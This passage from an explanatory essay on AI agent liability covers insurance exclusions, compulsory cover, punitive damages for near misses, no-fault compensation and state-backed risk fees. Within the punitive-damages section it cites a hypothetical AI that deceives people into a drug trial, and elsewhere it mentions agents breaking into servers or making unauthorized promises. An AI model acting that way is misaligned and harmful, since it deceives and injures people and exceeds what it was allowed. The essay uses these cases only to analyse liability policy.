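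Insurers also have to price the risk before they have seen many claims. If they put it at 10 percent when it is 2 percent, they will charge $5 million, and firms will shut down agents that are worth running. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that claims records will always lag behind the technology, so insurers should test each customer's agent instead. Insurers would run ordinary trials to measure how often it fails and attack it deliberately to measure how badly. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for agents.

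Insurance against hacking gives some evidence that insurers can reduce harm. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured businesses' losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. But the gap may exist because careful businesses are more likely to buy insurance, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical of insurers' effect on security.

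### What insurers covered in 2026

Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reports that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI comes from older policies that don't mention it. This "silent" cover helps victims, because the insurer may have to pay whether or not software caused the harm. But insurers have not charged for the AI risk, and they have begun to exclude it.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add the Insurance Services Office's standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. The broadest one excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The last category usually includes defamation, so a lender with this exclusion might have to pay the nurse out of its own money.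 According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests.

Another insurer, W. R. Berkley, goes further in its policies for directors and professionals. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

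Insurers that have permission to use an AI exclusion may not use it, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) notes that how widely they do may not be clear until companies renew their policies. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and described claims so far as very limited (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest in the issue because Marsh earns its money by arranging cover.

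Some specialist insurers now sell cover for AI risks. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists limits of $50 million at AIUC, which ties cover to an audit, and $25 million at Armilla. It compares the risks that 26 products and exclusions address, using mostly public materials, so it shows what insurers advertise, not what they would pay. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that few companies have bought such policies.

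A $50 million limit would be just enough to cover the firm in the example, if an insurer would offer that much to a firm worth $2 million. But a defect in a popular model could cause accidents at thousands of firms at once, and three developers supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such correlated losses across insurers. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would protect the insurers, but if an agent breaks into an outsider's server because of how the developer trained its model, the outsider could get nothing.

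### Do insurers require human approval?

Insurers have started to ask about human approval, but few seem to insist on it. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an industry source who sees insurers looking for human involvement but cannot confirm that AI governance is a standard criterion yet. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask how often reviewers override the agent, which is more useful than asking whether reviewers exist. They also suggest that insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for good safeguards, as cyber insurers do.

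AIUC's standard lists human approval of sensitive actions as a "supplemental control" that a company can select. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives an example about unauthorized refunds that relies first on approved tools, transaction limits and records of what the agent did. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands, so an insurer has good reason not to require a human reviewer in every case.

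Some insurers consider whether a person oversaw the agent only after an accident. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly denying claims over agents' unauthorized promises, citing clauses that exclude "unvetted machine-learning decisions". Such a clause gives a firm a reason to have a person check the agent's decisions, but only if the firm has enough assets to worry about losing its cover. Otherwise, the most careless firms may skip the check, and their victims go unpaid. Insurers can avoid this by charging firms without such checks higher premiums from the start, instead of denying their claims later.

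### What compulsory insurance did to drivers

Many American states made car insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault laws between 1970 and 1998. Under a no-fault law, drivers claim from their own insurers after an accident and have a limited right to sue each other. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared road deaths across all 50 states and the District of Columbia over this period, using the changes in the law to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states.

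Each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2 percent. The economists attributed this to moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. They also found that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6 percent, but a 2001 RAND study by David Loughran found no significant effect of these laws on fatal accidents.

These results correspond to the third row of the table, in which the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is. Car insurers at the time knew a driver's age and past claims but not whether the driver was speeding. AI agents leave records of almost everything they do, and Trout and colleagues note that these records can show whether a checkpoint is triggered as designed. To learn whether the reviewer was paying attention, an insurer would also have to plant mistakes for the reviewer to catch.

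In another respect, the example of cars may understate the danger of full insurance. A fully insured driver still has a reason to be careful, because a crash could kill them. A firm whose agent harms only strangers doesn't face that risk, so full insurance at a flat price could reduce its care even more.

### The UK's rule for self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person in the car. The victims don't have to find a defect in the software or wait for anyone to settle who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

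If an owner fails to install a safety-critical update, the insurer may refuse to pay the owner, but it must still pay an injured outsider and can then try to recover the money from the owner. An AI exclusion, by contrast, lets the insurer refuse to pay the outsider because of a contract the outsider had no part in.

A similar rule for agents would help people whose claims are too small to justify a lawsuit. An insurer handles thousands of claims and can afford to hire an expert to determine whether the deployer or the developer caused a pattern of accidents. It may also have better access to their records than a victim would.

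Cars are easier to insure than agents because the government registers them and can check that each one has cover. A law on agents would need to define which ones require insurance, perhaps those that can move money or log in to other people's systems. Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles covers injury and property damage (up to £1.2 million for property) but not pure economic loss, so a copy of it for agents would not have paid Hugging Face's investigators. The British scheme has hardly any track record, because the government planned to bring in the full system for approving self-driving vehicles only in the second half of 2027.

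### Punitive damages for near misses

Compulsory insurance cannot cover a disaster that would bankrupt the insurers as well. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such disasters. He argues for strict liability, and also for punitive damages when a developer's system causes a smaller accident of a related kind, so that the developer pays for the risk of disaster. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

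His example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into joining, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, which could have caused much greater harm.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's share of the punitive damages:

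S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is this victim's loss, and CT is all the ordinary harm the system causes. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and EA is the average of EP across all the ordinary harm.

Suppose an AI system created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm, N, is $1 billion. The system has caused $20 million of ordinary harm, and one patient suffered $2 million of it. If the patient's injury reveals an average amount about the danger, the punitive damages are a tenth of N, or $100 million, because the patient suffered a tenth of the ordinary harm. If the system deceived the patient, and preventing such deception would reduce the risk of disaster twice as much as average, the punitive damages are $200 million. If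 the patient's loss came from a billing error that reveals almost nothing about the danger, they might be $10 million.

The developer cannot reduce this bill much by preventing only small accidents, because N stays the same and is divided among fewer victims. To reduce the bill substantially, it has to reduce the risk of disaster. However, a developer that prevents every small accident, or settles every claim before trial, pays nothing for N.

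Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, has four criticisms of this idea:

- It is unprecedented, and may violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Accidents that are a good guide to the risk of disaster may be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates will vary wildly and ignore much of the available information.
- Companies will receive such a vague signal that they may spend the money on lawyers instead of safety.

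The first criticism is serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million in actual damages, and wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to actual damages would be constitutional. The patient's $100 million would be 50 times the loss. Weil accepts that N is hard to estimate, and suggests that testing the model could show whether it can cause a particular disaster and how likely it is to do so.

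The proposal works only if the defendant can pay. It could work against OpenAI or Google, but the patient's ordinary damages would bankrupt a firm worth $2 million. Weil would also require insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, although some states, including California, don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

### A compensation scheme like workers' compensation

American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, usually through compulsory insurance. Injured workers receive fixed benefits and generally cannot sue the employer. Logue proposes a similar federal scheme for physical injuries caused by AI. An agency would decide claims using a schedule of benefits, and victims would lose their right to sue under state law for those injuries.

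Logue gives three conditions for such a scheme. Of the parties that liability can influence, the business must be the one that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Consumers must have little reason to protect themselves, partly because health insurers don't charge more to people who use riskier AI products. And the remaining accidents must be separate events that an insurer can pool.

Financial AI fails the third condition. If an AI adviser recommends shares and the market falls, all its customers lose money at once, and no adviser could have prevented it. A no-fault scheme would make the adviser insure its customers against market falls. Logue would therefore leave financial AI to existing law, including a heightened duty of care for advice and strict liability for failures of execution.

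Logue's reasoning fits investment advice better than accidents in which agents harm outsiders. When an agent charges the wrong card, the loss does not depend on the stock market, and an insurer can pool it with similar losses. The error resembles a failure of execution, for which Logue would still keep strict liability.

Logue's plan would make the business pay for every covered injury, so the rise in deaths under no-fault car laws, which relieved careless drivers of liability, is a weak objection to it. A better objection is that fixed benefits usually fall short of the full loss, so businesses would pay too little. The plan would also rule out Weil's punitive damages for the injuries it covers.

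### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout instead proposes charging developers before any accident happens. A developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster, and the government would cover the damage if a disaster occurred. The fee for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be $1 billion. If $200 million of safety work halved the risk, the fee would fall by $500 million.

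Trout argues that governments already insure against disasters without charging for it, because no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims. The US government has charged nuclear plants fees for such insurance, but it calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so an operator that made its plant safer paid the same as before.

To set better fees, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. A developer would still want a low fee, so the agency could ignore its answers when setting that developer's fee. Competitors would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger from each other's models, but Trout hopes independent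 experts would outweigh them.

The method has had few real tests, and experts could all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects on more political grounds that state-backed compensation can leave profits with companies while taxpayers bear the losses. An accurate fee would address this, but a government that wants to attract AI companies will be tempted to set it too low. Trout also admits that even governments couldn't pay for the very worst disasters, such as human extinction. The fee would still give developers a reason to avoid them, because developers would pay it before any disaster happened.

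*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Weil and others, 2026) suggests combining several of these approaches. Frontier AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators have done. Each developer would then have a financial reason to check the others' safety, and the state would cover only losses beyond what the mutual and private investors could pay.

Trout's fee and the mutual apply only to companies that train very large models. Neither would apply to a firm worth $2 million that downloads an open model and gives it hacking tools. A state would need to require that firm to carry insurance, or to install the checkpoint before it turns the agent on.
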